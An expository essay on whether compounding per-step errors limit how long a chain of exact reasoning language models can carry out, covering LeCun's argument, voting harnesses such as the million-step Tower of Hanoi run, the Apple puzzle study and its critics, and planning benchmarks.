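LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant, and that the model never recovers from an error. He states the first assumption on his slide, and *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

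Independence matters less than this suggests. Let $e_i$ be the probability of an error at step $i$ when all the earlier steps were right. The probability of a perfect chain is then $(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$, whether or not the errors are independent. This probability shrinks exponentially as long as $e_i$ stays above some fixed positive number. In the cups puzzle, the model does the same kind of update at every step, so $e_i$ has no obvious reason to fall towards zero.

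The assumption about recovery makes a much bigger difference. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps, but at each step after a mistake it has a 20 per cent chance of noticing and repairing it. With error rate $e$ and repair rate $r$, the probability that its current row is right after $n$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

This levels off at $0.2/0.21$, or about 95 per cent, however long the chain gets. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed* makes the same objection informally, arguing that a model can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, accepts LeCun's algebra and treats recovery as an empirical question.

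Recovery also depends on whether the model can still read the list of swaps. While the list is in the context window, the model can check any row against it. If the system has replaced the list with a summary that contains a wrong row, the model has no source for checking that row.

The simple formula describes real models fairly well on short chains without much checking. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* tested models on three kinds of task with between 5 and 50 steps, fitted a curve of the form $p^N$ to the results, and found it a useful approximation. Fifty steps are too few to show whether the curve continues to zero or levels off.

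### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns with no mistakes. Larger models lasted longer, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

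Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused the drop. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, models of more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them.

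Self-conditioning doesn't affect the chance of a perfect run, because it starts only after the first mistake. But it makes recovery less likely, so LeCun's third assumption is closer to true for models that self-condition.

Making the models bigger did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their answers only partly removed it. Two other approaches worked better. Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring back to those answers. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns from the prompt reduced the effect.

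Written reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. With a required accuracy of 80 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors simply compounded, GPT-5 would be making about one mistake in 9,750 additions and Claude about one in 1,940. These results are weak evidence about the depth of reasoning, because a model can add up parts of the list separately, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe their findings as observations about current models, not as inherent properties of transformers.

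Results on harder tasks are less favourable. *LongCoT* is a benchmark of 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic that take tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Each step is designed to be manageable for leading models, but the best score at release was 9.8 per cent, from GPT 5.2. The model must plan a network of connected steps as well as carry them out, so the low scores can't be attributed to compounding errors alone.

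### A million moves without a mistake

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Researchers at Apple found that reasoning models failed with far fewer disks.

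Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got through the 20-disk puzzle without a single wrong move. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, and gave it no tools. The harness, which is the software around the model, handled each move as follows:

1. It sent the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and asked for one move and the resulting position.
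2. It discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It kept asking until one answer had $k$ more votes than any other.
4. It passed the winning position on to a new call for the next move.

The well-known strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Each call contained only the information needed for one move, so the input did not grow or include a record of the model's own mistakes. In preliminary tests the per-step error rate hardly changed as the number of disks increased.

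### What a lead of k votes buys

Meyerson and colleagues calculate the chance that a vote picks the right move by assuming the worst case, in which all wrong replies agree on the same wrong answer. Each reply is right with probability $p$.

Consider any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains $w$ wrong votes, it must contain $w+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now swap right and wrong throughout. This gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first probability is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times the second. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the total chances of a right and a wrong outcome are in the same ratio. They must add up to 1, which gives

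$$P(\text{right move}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For $p = 0.99$, the fraction $(1-p)/p$ is 1/99, so each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer. The whole puzzle requires this to go right 1,048,575 times:

| Lead required, $k$ | Chance of a wrong decision per move | Expected wrong moves in the whole puzzle | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
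| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | About $10^{-4577}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Less than $10^{-46}$ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 98.9% |

With $k = 3$, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a million, and the puzzle has about a million moves, so we should expect roughly one mistake. With $k = 4$, we should expect about a hundredth of one. The extra reliability takes only about one more reply per move. When a vote nearly always picks the right move, it needs on average about $k/(2p-1)$ replies, which is 3.1 for $k = 3$ and 4.1 for $k = 4$. For a task 99 times as long, increasing the required lead by just one vote would keep the expected number of mistakes about the same.

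Errors therefore still compound, but the designers can reduce the error rate per decision faster than the task grows. Under LeCun's formula, a fixed model writing a single chain has no way to reduce its error rate like this.

Voting works this well only if the pieces are small. If each call had to produce $m$ moves, all of them would be right with probability only $p^m$, and the system would have to generate many replies to get a usable vote. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that giving each call 1,000 moves would make the puzzle more than 10,000 times as expensive to solve. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that a majority vote over finished answers barely increased the number of additions models could do.

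### Models, error rates and cost

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on a random sample of moves. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had a comparable error rate and was much cheaper. They estimated that choosing it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but they found the service that hosted it less reliable.

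The error rate of gpt-4.1-mini was around one in 1,000 for short replies. It rose to roughly one in ten for replies of more than about 700 tokens, so the harness discarded them. If errors are independent and occur at the short-reply rate, a lead of three votes gives a 99.9 per cent chance of a perfect run. Meyerson and colleagues aimed for at least 95 per cent and used this lead ($k = 3$), which required more than three million calls. A short reply had 256 tokens and the limit was 750, so the model wrote something like one to two billion tokens to solve a puzzle that an ordinary program solves in a moment.

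### Errors that every sample shares

The calculation assumes that a second reply to the same prompt is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake. In an early check, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. This is weak evidence because, with an error rate of one in 1,000, independent errors would coincide on an average of only 0.01 moves out of the 10,000, so the check could easily have missed a few difficult positions.

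The full run did contain some shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two replies would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in a million. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they included long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding the long and badly formatted replies removed some of the shared errors, and this mattered more than the effect on the average error rate.

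Move 10,241 was the worst case and took 18 votes to settle. One peg held ten smaller disks on top of disk 14, and the correct move was to take disk 2 from the top. In several replies the model read the list of disks from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. The correct move was still the most common answer, so it won the vote.

Voting doesn't help when the model's most likely move is wrong. Suppose that at one position the model gives the same wrong move 60 per cent of the time and the right move otherwise. If voting continues until one move leads by three votes, the right move wins with probability $1/(1+1.5^3)$, or 23 per cent. Requiring a lead of ten votes reduces this to less than 2 per cent. One such position is enough to ruin a task of a million steps. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, so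 that the same wording doesn't trigger the same mistake every time.

### Who supplied the steps?

People did the planning in this experiment. They decided that one step would be one move, wrote the strategy into every prompt, and built the harness that stored the position. The model only had to read three lists, apply a two-line rule and copy the lists with one change. Meyerson and colleagues say they set out to test execution separately from insight, and their result is strong evidence about execution. It doesn't show that a language model could have worked out how to divide the task into steps small enough to do reliably.

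Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Software can check whether two replies to a Hanoi position match, but two drafts of a contract clause may be worded differently and both be acceptable. Another model could judge whether the drafts agree, but it would make errors too.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model choose how to break down multiplication problems. It used some calls to propose ways to split a problem into two smaller ones, others to vote on the proposals, and others to solve the pieces. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. These are small problems with a well-known method. Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question whether there are important tasks that nobody can feasibly break down in this way.

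### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the leading argument for a much lower limit in *The Deterministic Horizon*. They report that unaided language models fall below 50 per cent accuracy on tasks requiring more than 19 to 31 exact steps, depending on the model, and they interpret this as evidence of an "architectural ceiling".

Their main test, PermutationProbe, resembles the cups puzzle in reverse. The model is given a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and a target order, and it must find a list of swaps between neighbours that puts the row in that order. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps needed, which ranges from 1 to 60. GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of puzzles at depth 10, 34 per cent at depth 30 and fewer than 10 per cent beyond depth 50. The horizon, $d^*$, is the depth at which accuracy crosses 50 per cent.

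Guo and colleagues tested twelve models under several conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps.

| Model | Alone | Told the minimum number of swaps | Urged to reason at length | With an exact solver | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 22.1 | 19.0 | 78.3 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6 | 29.8 | 25.3 | 85.2 | 28 |
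| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 34.2 | 29.1 | 89.7 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 93.6 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7 | 45.9 | 40.4 | 93.1 | 29 |

To explain the decline, Guo and colleagues replace the constant error rate with one that rises along the chain, $\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + cd$. Adding up the errors over $m$ steps gives

$$P(\text{no errors}) \le \exp\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{c\,m(m+1)}{2}\right)$$

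For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues estimate $\epsilon_0 = 0.02$ and $c = 0.001$, which puts the error rate at 2 per cent at the start and 4 per cent by step 20. The $m^2$ term makes accuracy fall faster than in LeCun's formula. Their formula matches the GPT-4o results well, but they chose its parameters to fit those results.

They also claim that extended reasoning causes the failures, but their design can't show this. They varied the depth of the puzzles, and deeper puzzles are harder. When they changed only how much they encouraged the model to write, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. Deeper puzzles also tend to have longer rows. Depth is the minimum number of swaps, which equals the number of pairs in the wrong order. Eight items form only 28 pairs, so every puzzle deeper than 28 has at least 12 items.

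In the comparison with tools, the solver finds the whole list of swaps, and the model only has to pass the puzzle in and copy the answer out. The large gap therefore supports the advice to use a program where one exists, but it doesn't measure how well a model could do the steps itself if they were better organised, such as with one swap per call.

### Is the horizon architectural?

Guo and colleagues begin their case for an architectural limit with an upper bound on how many states one attention layer can distinguish. With rough figures for GPT-4o, the bound is about $2^{18{,}425}$ states. They acknowledge that this bound has no effect on the puzzle, because 16 items have only about $2^{44}$ possible orders. They propose instead that as the chain grows, attention spreads over more text and retrieves the current state less accurately. They found that attention was more spread out where accuracy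 was lower, but both change with depth. They calculate that the spreading they measured explains about 11 per cent of the rise in errors, and they did not measure the mechanism they think explains the rest.

Guo and colleagues also found that the horizon grew roughly with the square root of the length of the model's vectors. That trend is based on only four models, two with about 7 or 8 billion weights and two with 70 or 72 billion, and they say a formula based on the total number of weights fits at least as well. o3-mini had the longest horizon, at 31 swaps, ahead of both the larger o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. They attribute this to its reasoning strategies. If a way of reasoning can extend the horizon, the architecture doesn't determine it. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort and describe those horizons as lower bounds. None of the twelve models is among the leading ones of autumn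 2026.

The main evidence against a training explanation is a single experiment. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions, and its accuracy on the deeper puzzles rose by 0.9 points. They had decided that a gain of at least five points would count against an architectural limit. We would also expect a small gain if this one small model needed more examples or a better format for the steps, and they list this as a limitation.

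The small network that Brösamle and Eckstein trained on Sudoku used summaries to follow an exact search through millions of tokens, so attention doesn't inherently limit a transformer to 31 steps. Their network got much further because of how it learned the steps and how much old text it had to read at each one.

A separate paper with the same main title, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), subtitled *Impossibility Results as Design Specifications for Trustworthy AI Systems*, defines the horizon differently, as the greatest depth at which the error rate per step stays below one half. It describes this as a limit of capacity, not of what transformers can express. It also calls the limit "architectural, not trained", because no amount of training data changes the number of layers or the length of the vectors. But the definition depends on the error rate, which training does change.

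## What did the puzzle and planning experiments show?

The most widely discussed evidence for a ceiling on reasoning models comes from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, and they suggested that current models may be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the study "pretty devastating to LLMs" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a CACM blog post. Other researchers soon found mistakes in the study, and Apple's team published a revised version in November 2025.

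### Four puzzles

One of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. In another, Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them. They have to swap sides by sliding into the space or jumping over one checker of the other colour, and they can't move backwards. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

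| Puzzle | Fewest moves for size $n$ | Size at which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | $2^n - 1$ | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 when $n = 3$ | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to $n$ | About 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. For each puzzle size, the researchers collected 25 answers per model and checked every move with a simulator, marking the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

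On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both types of model failed almost every time.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, even though most of their answers were far below the token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how reasoning scales. But training determines when a transformer stops writing, and nothing in the architecture makes it write less when a problem is harder.

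Since the models could write out their steps, the results don't test the limit on a single pass. They also can't establish a hard ceiling, because they come from a few trained models and puzzles of limited size. They could still show that training had not produced a reliable method, or that the models' errors accumulated.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "almost perfect" means 24 right answers out of 25, it erred on about 0.13 per cent of moves. At that rate it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about 71 per cent of the time, but it hardly ever did. It also tended to make its first mistake earlier on larger puzzles, around move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. Its chance of failing therefore depended on the size of the puzzle as well as the number of moves.

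### Did the models run out of room?

The best-known reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. It argues that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because they had no room to write out the answer. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a solution for $N$ disks takes about

$$10\,(2^N - 1)$$

tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which is more than Claude and the DeepSeek models could write. Apple's revised version leaves out every Hanoi puzzle with more than twelve disks.

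But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. The first version of Lawsen's comment avoided this problem by assuming that a model writes out the whole list again at every step, which would put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. That version also gave different numbers of tokens per move in its text and its formula. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before reaching the limit, suggests that they chose to stop early, and quotes a model that broke off because the answer was getting too long.

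Apple's data count against this explanation. In the eight-disk puzzle, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Stopping early would leave a model's list unfinished, but it wouldn't make the moves already written illegal.

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus also points out that 255 moves fit easily within the limit, though he agrees that Apple should have dealt with the longer puzzles. His later post, *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calls Lawsen's comment an error-ridden joke and reports that its creator has admitted this. The comment does contain errors, but it also identified a real flaw in the River Crossing tests.

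Apple's revision also tests whether random sampling caused the failures. Normally the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a long answer has many chances for an unlikely mistake. When DeepSeek-R1 always used its most probable token, it still collapsed at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18 per cent of puzzles of that size. Sampling alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, because at some point the model's most probable token was wrong.

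### Crossings that nobody could make

The River Crossing puzzle has a solution for any number of pairs if the boat holds at least four people. With a boat for $k$ people, where $k$ is two or three, it has one only if

$$n \le 2k - 1$$

A three-person boat can take at most five pairs across. Apple's original tests used this boat for six or more pairs and counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure. The revised version covers fewer than six pairs, on the grounds that larger puzzles need a bigger boat, which changes their structure.

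Shojaee and colleagues reply that this doesn't affect their conclusion, because their models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. This is a fair defence of the result for those models, but not for reasoning models in general. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two.

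Gemini also reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This task needs very little planning, although Dellibarda Varela and colleagues present it as highly complex. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. Each actor always stays with their own agent, so the crossings never break the safety rule.

The hardest case was five pairs with a boat that holds three, which has few valid routes and no obvious pattern. Gemini used the most tokens there and succeeded least often, so solution length is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model. Shojaee and colleagues accept this when they compare different puzzles. They suggest that their models did worse at River Crossing than at the Tower of Hanoi because the web has fewer examples of it, which would mean the failure came from training.

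Blocks World had a different problem. Apple's original prompt, as quoted by Lawsen, asked for the shortest sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. A method designed for the puzzle can easily find a nearly shortest solution, but finding the shortest is NP-hard. A model that followed the instructions could have spent its effort on a much harder problem than the simulator required. The prompt in the revised version no longer asks for the shortest solution.

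### Programs and supplied algorithms

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models nearly always wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence that a model can reason through the steps. Both they and Marcus compare writing a program to using software in an exam on integration by hand. Marcus also counts the result as a success for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs. For someone who only needs the puzzle solved, the program is clearly the better answer because running it takes very little computation, but it doesn't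 show whether the model could reliably carry out the steps itself.

Apple found that the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi. Critics replied that the models probably knew this algorithm already. Apple's revised paper therefore repeats the test with Checker Jumping and reports the same result.

The algorithm for Checker Jumping, however, is a general search that tries every permitted move and backs up when it gets stuck, so the model still has to find the solution. The Hanoi algorithm determines every move, but it is recursive. To move eight disks, it first moves seven, which means first moving six, and so on, and the model has to keep track of these unfinished tasks while it writes. The harness in the million-step run by Meyerson and colleagues supplied a much simpler rule, which depends only on the current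 position and the previous move.

This difference may also explain a result from Dellibarda Varela and colleagues. They asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the last one ended. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. Because no single answer was long, they attribute the failures to weaknesses in reasoning. But their prompts were close to Apple's standard ones, which give the rules of the puzzle and no strategy, so a model given a half-moved tower has to work out where each disk should go next, starting from the largest. When two copies of Gemini took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

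### The same puzzles on newer models

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) reran the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping on o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Abbé is affiliated with Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. The models had no tools, but the prompt gave them a complete strategy for choosing each move. Asking for one move per call generally worked better than asking for the whole solution in one response.

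With up to 12 disks, o4-mini got every Hanoi move right at least 92 per cent of the time, so voting could correct its mistakes. In Checker Jumping, the models got most moves right almost every time, but got a few wrong more than half the time. On those moves, the models usually picked the right move and then miscopied the board. For example, o4-mini left out one checker from a long row of red ones, while GPT-5.2 added an extra blue one.

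This is the copying problem that signposts address. The red checkers are indistinguishable, whereas each Hanoi disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they didn't test this.

Voting on single moves can't correct such consistent mistakes, but a model that gets a move wrong from the current position may get it right when it starts one move earlier. When votes disagree, Pushkin and Abbé therefore prompt the model for the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. They discard any answer that contradicts the moves already made, then take a vote on the move in question.

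With ordinary voting, GPT-5.2 solved all the puzzles with 14 checkers of each colour and 96 per cent of those with 16, but only 20 per cent of those with 13 and none with 15 or 17. If solution length set the limit, we wouldn't expect a model to do better with 16 than with 13. The new method solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers of each colour and 80 per cent of those with 17, which take 323 moves. Different models also had trouble with largely different moves, so the hard steps aren't a property of the puzzle.

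The models Apple tested had collapsed at 24 moves, but they had to find the strategy themselves and give the solution in one response. The newer results are therefore evidence only about carrying out a plan, not about finding one. Doing this reliably can also take many tokens. For the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 wrote about 43 million tokens per solution, or roughly 135,000 per move.

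Experiments with much smaller models show how strongly training affects the results. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on the same four puzzles. T5 solved 97 per cent of Blocks World puzzles and 81 per cent of larger ones with eight to ten blocks. In the Tower of Hanoi, it could only move a single disk.

The paper attributes the failure to the puzzle's recursive structure, which it says a direct mapping from question to answer can't represent. But each move in the shortest Hanoi solution can be calculated from its number without recursion. The number of the disk to move is one more than the number of zeros at the end of the move's number in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so it moves disk 3. The failure is therefore better evidence that training didn't find this simple solution than that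 a direct mapping can't represent one.

### From Blocksworld to planning competitions

Research on whether language models can plan began with a similar puzzle, Blocksworld. From 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested models on it and on a disguised version that renames the actions and objects but leaves the problem unchanged. The Blocksworld tasks in their benchmark, PlanBench, have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Early models were unreliable on the ordinary version and failed almost completely on the disguised one. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did much better in 2024.

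The disguise is a useful test because both versions of the problem require the same amount of computation, so a model that relies only on the problem's structure should do equally well on both. A network that can solve the ordinary version could also solve the disguised one with suitable weights. When a model solves only the ordinary version, the cause is therefore what it has learned.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on much harder problems. It used 360 newly generated tasks in eight areas taken from an international planning competition, including logistics, lifts and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. The models received a formal description of each task and could not use tools, and a separate program checked their plans. The paper compared them with classical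 planners, which are search programs built for such tasks and had up to 30 minutes per task.

| System | Ordinary tasks solved, out of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a widely used planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

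Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. These results overturn the older conclusion that language models can't plan beyond very small problems. They also undermine any argument that the early failures revealed a limit of transformers.

Gemini often recognised the original problem behind the disguise, but only in four of the eight areas, such as Sokoban. Recognising the problem could have helped it recall a method. But with the disguise, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in those four areas and seven fewer in the other four, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success.

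The results varied widely between areas. Gemini solved 44 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23 at making sandwiches for children with different allergies, where the same actions repeat many times. At planning the work of planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The comparison counts any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. The planners also often finish within seconds on a single processor core, while the language models need large clusters of expensive hardware.

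### Showing a model how to search

Some low scores reflect how researchers prompted the model. In *Rethinking the Unsolvable*, Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that most studies reporting a ceiling use direct prompting, which gives the model a few example problems and answers without showing how to break a problem down. They took 100 of the hardest tasks from a trip-planning benchmark, which resemble the travelling salesperson problem, and changed only the examples in the prompt and whether the model's thinking mode was on.

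| Examples in the prompt | Claude 3.7, thinking off | Claude 3.7, thinking on | Qwen3, thinking off | Qwen3, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems and answers only | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Worked steps, with no backtracking | 2% | 26% | 0% | 24% |
| A worked search that backs out of dead ends | 3% | 40% | 0% | 30% |

Neither change helped much alone. Together they raised Claude's score from zero to 40 per cent with the same weights, so the near-zero scores did not reflect a limit of the architecture, or even of that trained model. Asking for three separate answers and keeping the best helped much less than thinking did.

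Apple had found no benefit from giving an algorithm to the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, the tasks were different, and Apple supplied pseudocode, while Xia and colleagues showed the model a search being carried out. Their method didn't work for every model and problem. Vertex Cover is an NP-hard problem about choosing points in a network so that every connection touches at least one chosen point. On this problem, the worked search raised Claude's score from 2 to 31 per cent with thinking on, but Qwen3 reached only 2 per cent. As in the million-step run, people supplied the method, so the experiment doesn't show that the models could have devised it.

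### Planning questions that didn't improve

Huang, Zhang and colleagues report less favourable results in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026). They tested open models with up to 27 billion weights on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some questions concern single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others concern all possible series of actions, such as whether any series can make some fact true, or which fact must become true at some point in every successful plan.

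To see whether one ability could explain the results, the researchers borrowed a method from educational testing. In the model that fitted best, the probability that system $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \cdot \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2})$$

Here $\theta_{i1}$ and $\theta_{i2}$ are two separate abilities, $b_{j1}$ and $b_{j2}$ are how much of each the question requires, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between each ability and its requirement into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two numbers, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the numbers are 0.95 and 0.1, the chance of a right answer is 9.5 per cent.

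The ability needed to answer questions about single steps grew with model size and with written reasoning, but the other ability hardly changed. The models could also keep notes in files about which states they had visited and which were dead ends. Of the eight models that could use this system properly, seven were no more accurate overall than with ordinary written reasoning.

Questions about every possible plan can be much harder than finding one plan, because showing that something can't happen means ruling out all the ways it might. A flat trend could reflect that difficulty, or training that rewards models for finding solutions but rarely for proving that none exists. Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal vectors whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for the models'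 own judgements. The networks therefore already contained some of the information needed for a better answer, which suggests that the models failed to use it rather than that they couldn't represent it.

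## Which evidence would tell the two views apart?

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus describes his "intellectual whiplash" at reading first that reasoning models collapse on simple puzzles, and then that they have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither result shows whether transformers have a ceiling, because the puzzles and the olympiad differ in too many ways; a useful experiment changes only one thing.

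Both views, as people usually state them, are nearly impossible to refute. The bounded view holds that there is always a larger problem that a given model can't solve, but this is also true of every laptop. Supporters of the written-steps view can answer any failure by asking for more tokens or more training. The views become testable once their supporters predict what will change the problem size at which a model gets half the answers right. If the architecture sets the limit, this size should stay roughly the same until someone changes the architecture. If written steps remove the limit, it should increase with better training, more tokens or more checking.

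| Change to the test | Bounded view predicts | Written-steps view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the problem, with each step equally hard | Beyond some length, errors per step rise and nothing short of a new architecture helps | Errors per step stay about level if each step's input does, and the tokens needed grow with the number of steps |
| Forbid written steps | Accuracy collapses on long problems | The same |
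| Forbid tools, allow unlimited notes | The score stays well below the score with tools | The score approaches the score with tools, at a higher cost |
| Let the model find the decomposition | Models succeed only when people supply the steps | Models get better at finding steps as training improves |
| Train different architectures on equal data | Another architecture pulls further ahead as problems get longer | The gap closes once the transformer writes steps |
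| Plot successive models on one difficulty curve | The point of failure settles at one place | The point of failure keeps moving |

### Why one score settles little

Suppose a model needs 20 tokens to write each row of cups and may write 10,000. It runs out of room after 500 swaps. If a limit of 20,000 tokens moved the failure to 1,000 swaps, we would know that the budget was the cause. But the model also makes mistakes. With a budget of $B$ tokens, $c$ tokens per step and a constant per-step error rate $e$, the point of failure is at roughly

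$$n \approx \min\left(\frac{B}{c},\ \frac{\ln 2}{e}\right)$$

steps. If the model gets one step in 1,000 wrong, the second term is 693. The larger budget would then move the failure only from 500 to 693 swaps, and more tokens would help only if the model used them for checking or voting.

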